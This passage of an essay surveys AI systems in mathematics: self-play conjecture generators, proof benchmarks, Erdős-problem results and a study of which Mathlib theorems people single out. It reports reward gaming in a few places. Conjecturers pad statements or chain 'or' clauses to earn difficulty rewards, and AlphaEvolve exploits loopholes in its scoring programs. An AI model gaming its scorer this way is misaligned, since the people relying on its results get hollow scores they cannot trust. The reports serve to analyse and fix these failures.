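A lower success rate means a harder statement. But a rate of zero could mean that the statement is false, that it is true but far too hard, or that the prover was unlucky. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, 32 attempts will all fail about 52 percent of the time. Systems that reward difficulty therefore usually look for statements with a low but nonzero success rate.

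Some systems use self-play, in which a conjecturer proposes statements and a prover tries to prove them. The conjecturer learns from statements that were hard for the prover, and the prover learns from its successful proofs, so both should gradually move on to harder mathematics.

Poesia, Broman and colleagues built a system of this kind called Minimo (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). It starts with only the axioms of a field and an untrained language model. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 conjectures and then searches for proofs. A filter on its output allows only well-formed statements.

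Minimo measures difficulty by the probability that the current model would choose the steps of the proof it found. If a proof has three steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the proof has probability 1/64. This is equivalent to measuring the surprisal of the proof (6 bits here), not of the statement. Minimo labels the least probable 10 percent of proofs in a batch "hard", the most probable 50 percent "trivial" and the rest "easy". It trains on the labelled statements so that it can aim for hard ones in the next round.

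At first, the model proves only 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures. Poesia and colleagues make use of failed proof searches by relabelling them. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 is bound to fail, but if it proves 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, Minimo stores that as a true statement with a proof. Without relabelling, the conjecturer went back to proposing easy statements.

With relabelling, the average proof of a group theory conjecture grew from 2.67 steps in the first round to 5 in the last. The model also got better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and solving 10 levels of a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on.

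STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, starts from a model that already knows how to write Lean proofs. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, repeat these steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a known theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and at each unproved statement in an existing collection.
3. Lean checks the proofs. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements with a success rate below 1/2.
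4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved between one and eight times out of 32, provided that the proof uses the lemma and the conjecture passes some further filters.

Over 48 rounds, the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier method. Many of the statements cannot be proved, for example because the original problem left out an assumption, so the maximum possible score is well below 100 percent. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and judged only seven provable.

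A similar run with Isabelle, another proof checker, shows why it is useful to train on statements that the prover can prove. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on the remaining LeanWorkbook statements succeeded, which gave the prover almost nothing to learn from. By contrast, it could prove at least 47 percent of the generated conjectures.

### Padded statements, and filters against them

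An easy way to make a proof harder is to make the statement more complicated. By Minimo's last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was this one, in which e is the element that changes nothing when multiplied by another:

*For every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).*

The left side is e. The right side simplifies to (g⁻¹)², since multiplying by e has no effect, and this equals e by assumption. The conjecture therefore reduces to e = e, but Minimo takes nine steps to prove it. Minimo's difficulty score favors such padding because every extra step multiplies the probability of the proof by at most 1, so a longer proof is usually scored as harder. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that Minimo mostly found harder conjectures by making them longer and more complicated. They attribute this to its fixed library, since it can't save a result as a lemma and build on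 it.

STP's conjectures are usually more natural, but some are odd. One starts from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, which means that the division leaves remainder 0. The new conjecture is that the remainder is at most 1. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and unlikely to appear in any collection, so it would do well on novelty. Another printed output assumes that a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, and includes the claim that

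1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

Each denominator is 1, so this is just 3 ≥ 3/4.

Dong and Ma added an "elegancy filter" to discourage artificially hard conjectures. It again uses the proof/statement ratio, dividing the length of the shortest proof found by the length of the conjecture, and discards the 20 percent of conjectures with the lowest ratios. The ratio is better suited to rejecting padded statements than to finding interesting ones, because a long statement with a short proof is often padded. But a short statement whose proof is a long, dull calculation easily passes the filter.

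The conjecturer's output also tended to be repetitive. In early experiments, most of its conjectures were about algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorem was about number theory. STP now gives more weight to conjectures whose embeddings are close to those of statements it hasn't yet proved, to keep the mix of topics similar to that of LeanWorkbook.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what happens when a system rewards difficulty without good filters. Its conjecturer takes an unsolved problem and writes a simpler, related one, which a prover attempts eight times. When the conjecturer was rewarded only for problems that the prover solved at least once but rarely, nearly all of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original problems. The conclusions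 also became almost ten times as long as those of the original problems.

A likely explanation is that "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is. This makes the statement safer to propose, while the prover still has to work out which part to prove.

Bailey and colleagues then added a Guide, a copy of the same language model that rates each new problem:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

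Relevance to the unsolved problem runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem has assumptions it doesn't need. A directly useful lemma with a single clear conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions gets a score of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score 0 regardless of the other ratings. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so it gets no reward for a hard problem whose conclusion has a complexity of 3 or 4.

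With the Guide, the length of the problems and the share with "or" stayed close to those of the originals. The prover also solved more of the original problems at every stage of training than it did without the Guide. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate the curves to estimate that it would eventually solve 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without. This gap of 1.6 points is small, since they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

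The Guide's standards came partly from Bailey and colleagues, who read the problems from a long test run, noted what was wrong with them and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark such problems down. If a conjecturer padded its problems in a different way, the Guide might need a new instruction.

Filtering statements one at a time can also leave a program with a large collection of similar theorems. Chen and Li (2026) show in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a self-play prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They point out that these theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

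They therefore propose measuring the diversity of what the prover knows. They link two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same success rate on both. A prover's score is the number of theorems within a fixed number of links of any theorem it can prove, so a prover with six theorems spread over two clusters can score higher than one with six in a single cluster. This would penalise endless arithmetic, but a collection with one dull theorem from every field could still score highly.

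### Hard for which prover, and for what purpose?

It may be unfair to judge these systems by how interesting their conjectures are. Dong and Ma wanted to train a better prover, and a dull but hard statement may help with that. Their results support this. When they left the proofs of generated conjectures out of the final training, the prover solved 58.3 percent of high-school competition problems instead of 61.2 percent, with 128 attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues' prover also did better with even the convoluted problems generated without the Guide than with no generated problems.

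However, contrived statements seem less useful for training than natural ones. Without the Guide, the conjecturer produced more problems that the prover could solve and learn from, yet the prover made less progress on the original problems. When the conjecturer also no longer received the unsolved problems, the prover did no better than with no conjecturer. The defence also applies less well to Minimo than to STP, because Poesia and colleagues hope that such a system will eventually discover deep mathematical theories.

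Some evidence suggests that persisting with hard statements can lead to interesting ones. Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, compared two ways of generating theorems with o3. The model either writes a statement and its proof together, or writes the statement first and then tries up to 16 times to prove it.

Suppose the model is equally likely to propose an easy theorem, which it proves half the time, and a hard one, which it proves 2 percent of the time. With one attempt each, it proves the easy theorem 25 times as often. With 16 independent attempts at each, it almost always proves the easy theorem and proves the hard one about 28 percent of the time, so the ratio falls below 4.

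Kasaura and colleagues compared two ways of generating theorems with a model, using three little-known concepts from topology. They renamed the concepts P1, P2 and P3 so that the model couldn't rely on its training data. Their target was a published theorem that if two sets have property P2, so does their intersection. Writing statements and proofs together produced an average of 328 theorems per run but never found the target in 20 runs. Writing the statement first produced only 106 theorems per run with the same budget, but found the target in 5 of 20 runs.

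This is encouraging, because the target is the hardest step in proving a result that topologists care about. But it is only one theorem, and Kasaura and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Someone who did not know would still have to pick it out from about a hundred others.

They also explain that they kept using o3 after newer models came out because they had designed the test around what o3 found difficult, and GPT-5 did too well from the start. Any difficulty score has this problem because it depends on both the statement and the prover. STP rewards a conjecture that it proves in 4 of 32 attempts, but gives the same conjecture no reward if training raises that to 20. Before Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, provers would have had a success rate of zero on the hypothesis, the same as on a false statement. A prover with that proof in its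 library could cite it and succeed every time.

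## What do benchmark scores and solved problems say about interest?

Self-play systems write their own statements, but most reports of AI progress in mathematics count how many problems a model has solved from a list that people wrote. These scores measure only whether the model's answers were right. Someone had already decided that each problem was worth asking, so if a solution is interesting because of the question, the credit belongs to whoever posed it.

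### Research questions with known answers

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions they had already answered with proofs of about five pages or less (*First Proof*, 2026). They had kept the answers off the internet so that a model couldn't look them up.

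Most of the ten questions are lemmas from longer works. Abouzaid and colleagues say that many are not important enough to publish on their own, and that it took significant effort to identify them as crucial steps. The models did not have to do that work, because they were given the lemmas as questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half of them, with varying degrees of human help.

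In the second round, the project ran four AI systems itself and recruited thirty experts to referee the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. That total counts each solved problem equally, however it was solved. One system solved a problem about random processes by a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem.

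The third round's results came out in October. According to First Proof (2026), the best system, ProofCouncil, which calls several models, answered nine of ten problems correctly for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven on its own for $36. Every problem had a correct answer from at least one system. The reviewers graded correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. The human proofs ran to at most 12 pages. The results are strong evidence that current systems can prove most statements of this size once somebody has found the right statement.

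### Open problems graded by significance

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that were unsolved when it chose them. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, review them. A custom program, called a verifier, checks each proposed solution.

Unlike First Proof, Epoch grades its problems by significance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

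- Moderately Interesting: the problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions.
- Solid Result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard.
- Major Advance: the typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would probably take the time to understand an outline of the solution.
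- Breakthrough: the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

The top two tiers come close to measuring interestingness directly, because they are predictions of how many mathematicians would take notice. These judgements are made before a problem is solved, and Epoch has had to revise some of them. In doubtful cases it deliberately chose the lower tier, because downgrading a problem after someone solved it would be disappointing.

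The benchmark's first AI solution settled a conjecture about hypergraphs from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated it Moderately Interesting. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that he expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal and planned to write it up. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. It had removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution in March, after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right.

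These removals are hard to interpret. The hypergraph conjecture was only seven years old, so it failed the ten-year condition whether or not anyone had solved it. But people may also think less of a problem once they learn that a model can solve it. If so, the tiers partly measure difficulty, and a problem can lose its place because a model solved it, even though the benchmark exists to record such solutions.

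By July the benchmark had 50 problems. In August, Epoch provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. It credited humans with solving a problem about the symmetries of polynomial roots, because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and changed the status of several problems.

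Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for individual systems. It retires each problem once someone solves it, and it estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. The verifiers also restrict the choice of questions, because a program can usually check an object but not a general argument. Romik points out that the format would have suited a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof.

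### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. He offered prizes for some, from $10 to thousands of dollars for those he thought important or difficult. In 2023 Bloom began collecting the questions on a website, which listed 565 as solved and 652 as open by August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

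Erdős problems are a convenient test because they form a long public list in areas that suit language models. They account for 14 of the 50 selected entries in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted claims about open problems, partly because they had already been collected.

"Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested how much that label is worth. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on all 700 problems then marked open. The agent's own checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders found 12 of these too ambiguous to mark and sorted the other 200:

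| What the graders found | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread or trivial version of the question | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Checking only for correctness would have given 63 successes, but only about one in sixteen was a new answer to the intended question. Many of the 50 misread questions were misread because a term had more than one accepted meaning. In one case, the error was in Erdős's own wording. Proving the results in Lean would not have revealed any of these problems.

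Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs, and it reduced the number of apparently new results from nine to four. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, though its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions amounted to a research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They say the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also think it plausible that people found these solutions years ago but didn't think them important enough to publish. A result can therefore be missing from the literature because it is uninteresting, which is another reason to distrust novelty as a proxy for interest.

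In May 2026 another DeepMind team avoided flawed proofs by working in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to a public library had formalised. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine came from a question that Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 and that several later papers had studied, so the solved problems weren't all minor, forgotten ones.

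In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. Whether the fifth is resolved depends on the meaning of "density". The agent settled two of the three parts of the sixth and proved only a variant of the seventh, so both remain open.

The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences. Gemini, a language model, had selected the 492 from a larger collection, with instructions to choose "mathematically interesting" but not famous ones. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on the same conjectures, most have probably received little attention. One person proposed 37 percent of them, and for 47 percent the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. The agent also proved a 1996 conjecture of Graffiti's about trees inside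 graphs. In this case programs produced both the conjecture and the proof, although Fajtlowicz had chosen the quantities Graffiti used.

Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For *FrontierMath Erdős* he therefore selected 68 open conjectures in advance. A conjecture qualified only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls this a very personal judgement. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his, and he left out some problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes.

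Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in total, GPT-6 Astra solved five. One was the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

DeepMind's agent solved 2.5 percent of its list, which contains whatever problems contributors had happened to formalise. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra solved 2.9 percent of Bloom's list, which contains problems that an expert picked for their interest. The scores are almost the same, so they do not show which list was chosen for interest.

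### Improved bounds and exploited loopholes

In many open problems, the goal is to find the best possible value of some quantity, so even partial progress can be scored. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of this kind, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Like EvoAbstract, AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve programs by trial and error, but its programs search for mathematical objects, which a scoring program then rates. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

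The size of an improvement says little about its interest. One problem concerns Kakeya sets in a grid of p × p × p points, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 101, that is 266,501 of the grid's 1,030,301 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and left the remainder as an unspecified multiple of p. The new bound is an improvement, but a slight one.

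AlphaEvolve's work on the related Nikodym sets was more fruitful. Its construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. Georgiev and colleagues simplified it by hand, brought in ideas from probability and obtained a better construction than any known before. One of them, Terence Tao, developed the result into a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's own construction was not the best possible and was useful mainly for the ideas it gave people, which a table of improved bounds does not record.

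AlphaEvolve sometimes got meaningless high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring programs, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One flaw was checking a condition only at selected points when it must hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scoring program tests it only at whole numbers, −sin²(πx) passes because it is 0 at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere else. Other loopholes came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. In other cases, the search drifted towards trivial solutions until somebody redesigned the scoring.

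### Why mathematicians valued the unit distance result

Some AI solutions have greatly impressed mathematicians, most clearly the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2n such pairs. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Most experts believed the conjecture. OpenAI's model constructed arrangements that break this bound for some fixed ε.

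The problem was already famous, so any solution would have attracted attention. But the mathematicians who praised the result also cared about the model's method, which used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this question. Quanta Magazine quotes Timothy Gowers of Cambridge as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

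Other people could also use the method. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few sums and many products, and the reverse is true of the first n powers of 2. The four found sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than expected. The version for whole numbers is still open and is on Bloom's list of 68.

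The unit distance result is therefore an exception to the rule that a solution's interest comes only from the question. Erdős posed the question, but much of what people admired was the model's connection between the two fields. A system can produce interesting mathematics without being able to choose a good problem.

The method was new to the problem but not to mathematics. Bloom makes this point in his commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, observing that AI had so far made progress with existing techniques, often in creative and unexpected ways. He suggests asking whether a solution's methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how people understand the area. Nobody could have answered the last two questions on the day of OpenAI's announcement, because they require later evidence, which Bloom thinks may take years or decades to arrive.

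### Counterexamples and proofs

The solved problems may also be a biased sample, because models could be better at some kinds of question than others. Gowers (2026) examined this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, shortly after OpenAI announced ten further results on August 1. He expected the answer to change quickly and presented his post as a record of early August 2026.

Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved by then were solved by counterexample. Besides the unit distance conjecture, these included the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and a long-standing question about whether all groups have a property called soficity. He added that models could also prove difficult statements.

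He also found it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One could say Vinogradov refuted the claim "for every N, some odd number larger than N is not the sum of three primes" by finding an N for which it fails. Nobody would call that N a counterexample, because all the difficulty is in proving that every odd number larger than N is the sum of three primes. Any statistic about counterexamples therefore depends on a judgement about where the difficulty lies.

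The pattern Gowers described did not last long. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples (21 percent) among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times reported and Lean's developers endorsed, is also a general argument, since no single example could prove a statement about infinitely many numbers. Only months earlier, Romik had predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly concern counterexamples or rare objects.

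### What the counts leave out

A count of solved problems is good evidence of ability when someone fixes the list in advance, reports the failures and checks that the answers address the intended questions. Under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in the main *FrontierMath Erdős* test show that a model can settle, without help, questions that experts care about. The total is much weaker evidence of whether the model could have recognised those questions as worth asking.

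*FrontierMath Erdős* can also miss valuable answers because it accepts only a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians sometimes regard a conjecture as dealt with once someone shows that it would imply a famous unsolved problem, since that explains the lack of progress. A model that discovered such a link would score nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this and say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They cite Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

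Counting how many problems a program solves from a list it wrote itself doesn't measure its ability to find problems. The program could score 100 percent by listing n + 0 = n and variations of it. If some problems had to remain unsolved, it could add a few hopeless ones. The score is meaningful for Erdős's problems because he didn't choose them to raise anyone's success rate.

First Proof's organisers consider finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things. But in June 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems find them.

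## Do the proxies predict what mathematicians single out?

One can test whether a program recognises the results that mathematicians already treat as important, even though it may be hard to test whether it can find good new questions. In *AI and artistic taste*, an online discussion among Lean users, Commelin (2021) asked whether an AI system could tell Mathlib's main results from its "helper lemmas", the small facts that people add to make later proofs easier. He guessed that 95 percent of the library was dull material of this kind.

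Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *REFACTOR*, tried something similar with Metamath, another formal library. They trained a neural network to imitate how people split long proofs into separate theorems. On unseen proofs, the network recovered 19.6 percent of the theorems people had separated out. It also extracted 16 new theorems, each used 733.5 times on average after Zhou and colleagues rewrote the existing proofs to use them. But this mainly tests whether a program can recognise what is worth reusing, and a very useful theorem can be uninteresting.

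Gangloff's November 2026 study addresses Commelin's question more directly. Gangloff treats each way of singling out theorems as evidence of what some group of people finds interesting, and works out which measurable features would have predicted that group's choices.

### Three records of people's choices

Gangloff took 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out those that only support Lean's own machinery, and recorded three ways in which people single them out:

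- Main results: the description at the top of a Mathlib file can list the file's main results. These lists contain 3,205 of the theorems, or about one in 74.
- Listed theorems: Mathlib's contributors keep four lists that link to theorems in the library. One covers 100 famous theorems, one is a longer list based on Wikipedia, one gives an overview of Mathlib, and one follows an undergraduate curriculum. They link to 414 of the theorems.
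- Named theorems: the note attached to a theorem may call it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". A text search found 1,684 of these. It also caught phrases like "Key technical lemma", but the results were similar for the 1,098 theorems named after a person.

The three records overlap little. About 10 percent of the theorems that are listed or named are both, and the other overlaps are smaller. No single record can therefore be a complete list of the interesting theorems in Mathlib.

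### From features to a score

The score combines 15 ex-ante features. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its assumptions, its surprisal under two language models, and how much it differs from earlier statements. Others describe the proof, such as the proof/statement ratio, how evenly the proof draws on different subfields, and the dependency height (the length of the longest chain of results below the theorem). Gangloff also computed ex-post features, such as the number of later uses, but kept them separate.

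Proofs are longer in some subfields than in others, so Gangloff replaces each measurement with its percentile within the theorem's subfield. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each feature:

probability of being singled out = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

The x's are the features and the w's are their weights. The constant b reflects how rarely the group singles anything out.

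In a simpler version with five features, dependency height has a weight of 0.46 and the proof/statement ratio has a weight of 0.34, both measured per standard deviation. A theorem one standard deviation above average on both and average on the other three has an s 0.80 higher than an average theorem's. This multiplies its odds of being singled out by e^0.80, or about 2.2, so a chance of 1 percent becomes about 2.2 percent.

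Gangloff fitted the weights on four fifths of Mathlib's files and tested the score on the rest, rotating until every file had been in the test set. Keeping each file whole matters because theorems in the same file tend to resemble each other. The AUROC compares only theorems from the same subfield.

For comparison, Gangloff had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate each statement from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without giving it the theorem's name.

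### How well the scores predict the choices

The table gives the AUROC for each record, where 0.5 is chance:

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage features | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Statement features | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof features | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
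| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The proof/statement ratio helps predict what people single out, but dependency height predicts it better on all three records. Height correlates closely with the length of the proof when everything it uses is written out (rank correlation 0.96). That length is close to the numerator of Aksenov and colleagues' reductive compression score, so the result gives their idea some support. Trivial facts about elaborate objects remain a problem, because they also have a large dependency height.

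Combining features works better than using any one of them. The best source of information depends on the record. Main results stand out mostly by their proofs, while listed and named theorems are fairly recognisable from their statements alone.

With these AUROCs, a reader looking for main results would still have to search through many other theorems. A subfield of 10,000 theorems with the usual share of main results would have about 135 main results. At an AUROC of 0.783, a main result would have on average about 2,140 unmarked theorems ranked above it. Adding the judge's rating reduces this to about 1,840.

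Since the features also use information from the proof, Gangloff showed the judge the proofs too, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems. On this subset, the judge scored 0.761 for main results, compared with 0.748 for the features, 0.820 compared with 0.775 for listed theorems, and 0.794 compared with 0.812 for named ones. Only the judge's lead on listed theorems is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

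Gangloff attributes the judge's lead to its having learned which results people teach and survey, which no feature of the theorem itself can contain. Gangloff notes that the lead is about as large on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of famous theorems, so it does not seem to depend on recalling famous results. However, a judge trained on all four lists would also do well on all of them, and Gangloff acknowledges that the judge's training data may include the files.

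### Which features raise or lower the score

Each feature can also rank the theorems on its own. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the theorems people single out tend to have lower values of that feature. The last column shows whether the feature raises or lowers a score fitted to all three records together, with the other features held fixed.

| Feature | Main results | Listed | Named | Effect on the score |
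|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.710 | raises |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.686 | 0.672 | 0.694 | raises |
| Spread over subfields | 0.636 | 0.651 | 0.657 | raises |
| Number of hypotheses | 0.561 | 0.649 | 0.681 | raises |
| Statement length | 0.502 | 0.603 | 0.652 | raises |
| Difference from earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 | raises |
| Difference from results the proof uses | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.410 | lowers |
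| Arguments left for Lean to infer | 0.430 | 0.439 | 0.474 | lowers |
| Surprisal (general model) | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 | lowers |
| Surprisal (theorem-proving model) | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.358 | unclear |

Gangloff trusts the signs of the weights more than their sizes, because weight can shift between closely related features without changing the predictions.

Listed theorems tend to have lower surprisal than unlisted ones, the opposite of what one would expect if surprising theorems were interesting. Under the general language model, a listed theorem has higher surprisal per token than an unlisted one in only about 30 percent of pairs. Ranking the least surprising statements first would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.70 on listed theorems, slightly better than the proof/statement ratio. Surprisal hardly distinguishes main results from other statements.

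A plausible reason is that language models were trained on many versions of well-known theorems, so the formula of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is familiar even when its name is hidden. Low surprisal would then indicate fame, and a discovery program could not use it to recognise an interesting theorem that nobody has seen. The result also fits the earlier point that surprisal is not what mathematicians mean by surprise. Paul and Jack Abad used "the unexpectedness of the result" as one of three criteria for their list of the hundred greatest theorems, according to *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a set of slides on the ACL2 prover.

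Difference from earlier results, a measure of novelty, helps a little to predict main results and is nearly useless for the other two records. Difference from the results a proof uses is harder to interpret. According to Gangloff's summary, closeness to those results lowers a theorem's score, but the printed figures imply the opposite. Closeness may raise the score because a large proof cites more results, so at least one of them is likely to resemble the theorem.

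Gangloff also measured difficulty on a sample of 8,539 theorems by giving a prover 32 attempts at each. It proved 8.2 percent of the theorems that people had singled out, 17.5 percent of comparable theorems that they had not, and 38.1 percent of theorems chosen at random. People tend to single out harder theorems, but difficulty alone predicts their choices with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56, partly because a prover that fails on most theorems gives most of them the same score. Adding difficulty to the features from the dependency graph raises the AUROC by about 0.01.

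### One taste or several?

If every group had its own idea of what is interesting, a discovery program would have to learn each one separately. To measure how much the groups agree, Gangloff fitted a single set of weights to all three records and calculated how much of each group's signal it keeps:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

For main results, the shared weights give an AUROC of 0.758 and the group's own weights give 0.783. The shared weights therefore achieve 91 percent (0.258/0.283) of the own weights' improvement over the chance level of 0.5. The corresponding figure is 99 percent for listed theorems and 98 percent for named ones.

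These percentages are somewhat too high, because the shared weights were fitted partly to the choices they then predict. Gangloff also ran a harder test, fitting weights to one record and applying them to another. Weights fitted to named theorems score only 0.706 on main results, which is 73 percent of the signal by the same formula. Across all six combinations, the share ranges from 73 to 95 percent. This still suggests considerable agreement, but a program working for an unfamiliar group will probably lose more than a few percent of the signal.

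Subfields seem to differ less than one might expect. Timothy Gowers once contrasted a problem-solving culture in combinatorics with a theory-building culture elsewhere, so Gangloff fitted separate weights for each subfield. These did slightly worse than the pooled weights, probably because each subfield has fewer examples. Separate weights for about 30 categories of research papers also did slightly worse. Mathematicians in different fields may still value different things that these features do not measure, such as whether a theorem classifies a family of objects or gives a sharp estimate.

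Mathematicians' individual tastes are stable enough to detect. Gangloff studied which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions of their papers. For each author, Gangloff split the papers into two halves, fitted weights separately to each half, and compared how the two sets of weights departed from the average. The correlation between the halves was 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. But accounting for an author's taste raises the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

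### Other libraries and research papers

Agreement within Mathlib could just reflect the habits of one community, so Gangloff applied the Mathlib weights to Metamath and HOL Light, two formal libraries with different logics and contributors. Only five features are available in all three libraries. The last column shows how well those features do with weights fitted to the library being tested.

| Library and record | Theorems singled out | AUROC with Mathlib's weights | AUROC with the library's own weights |
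|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
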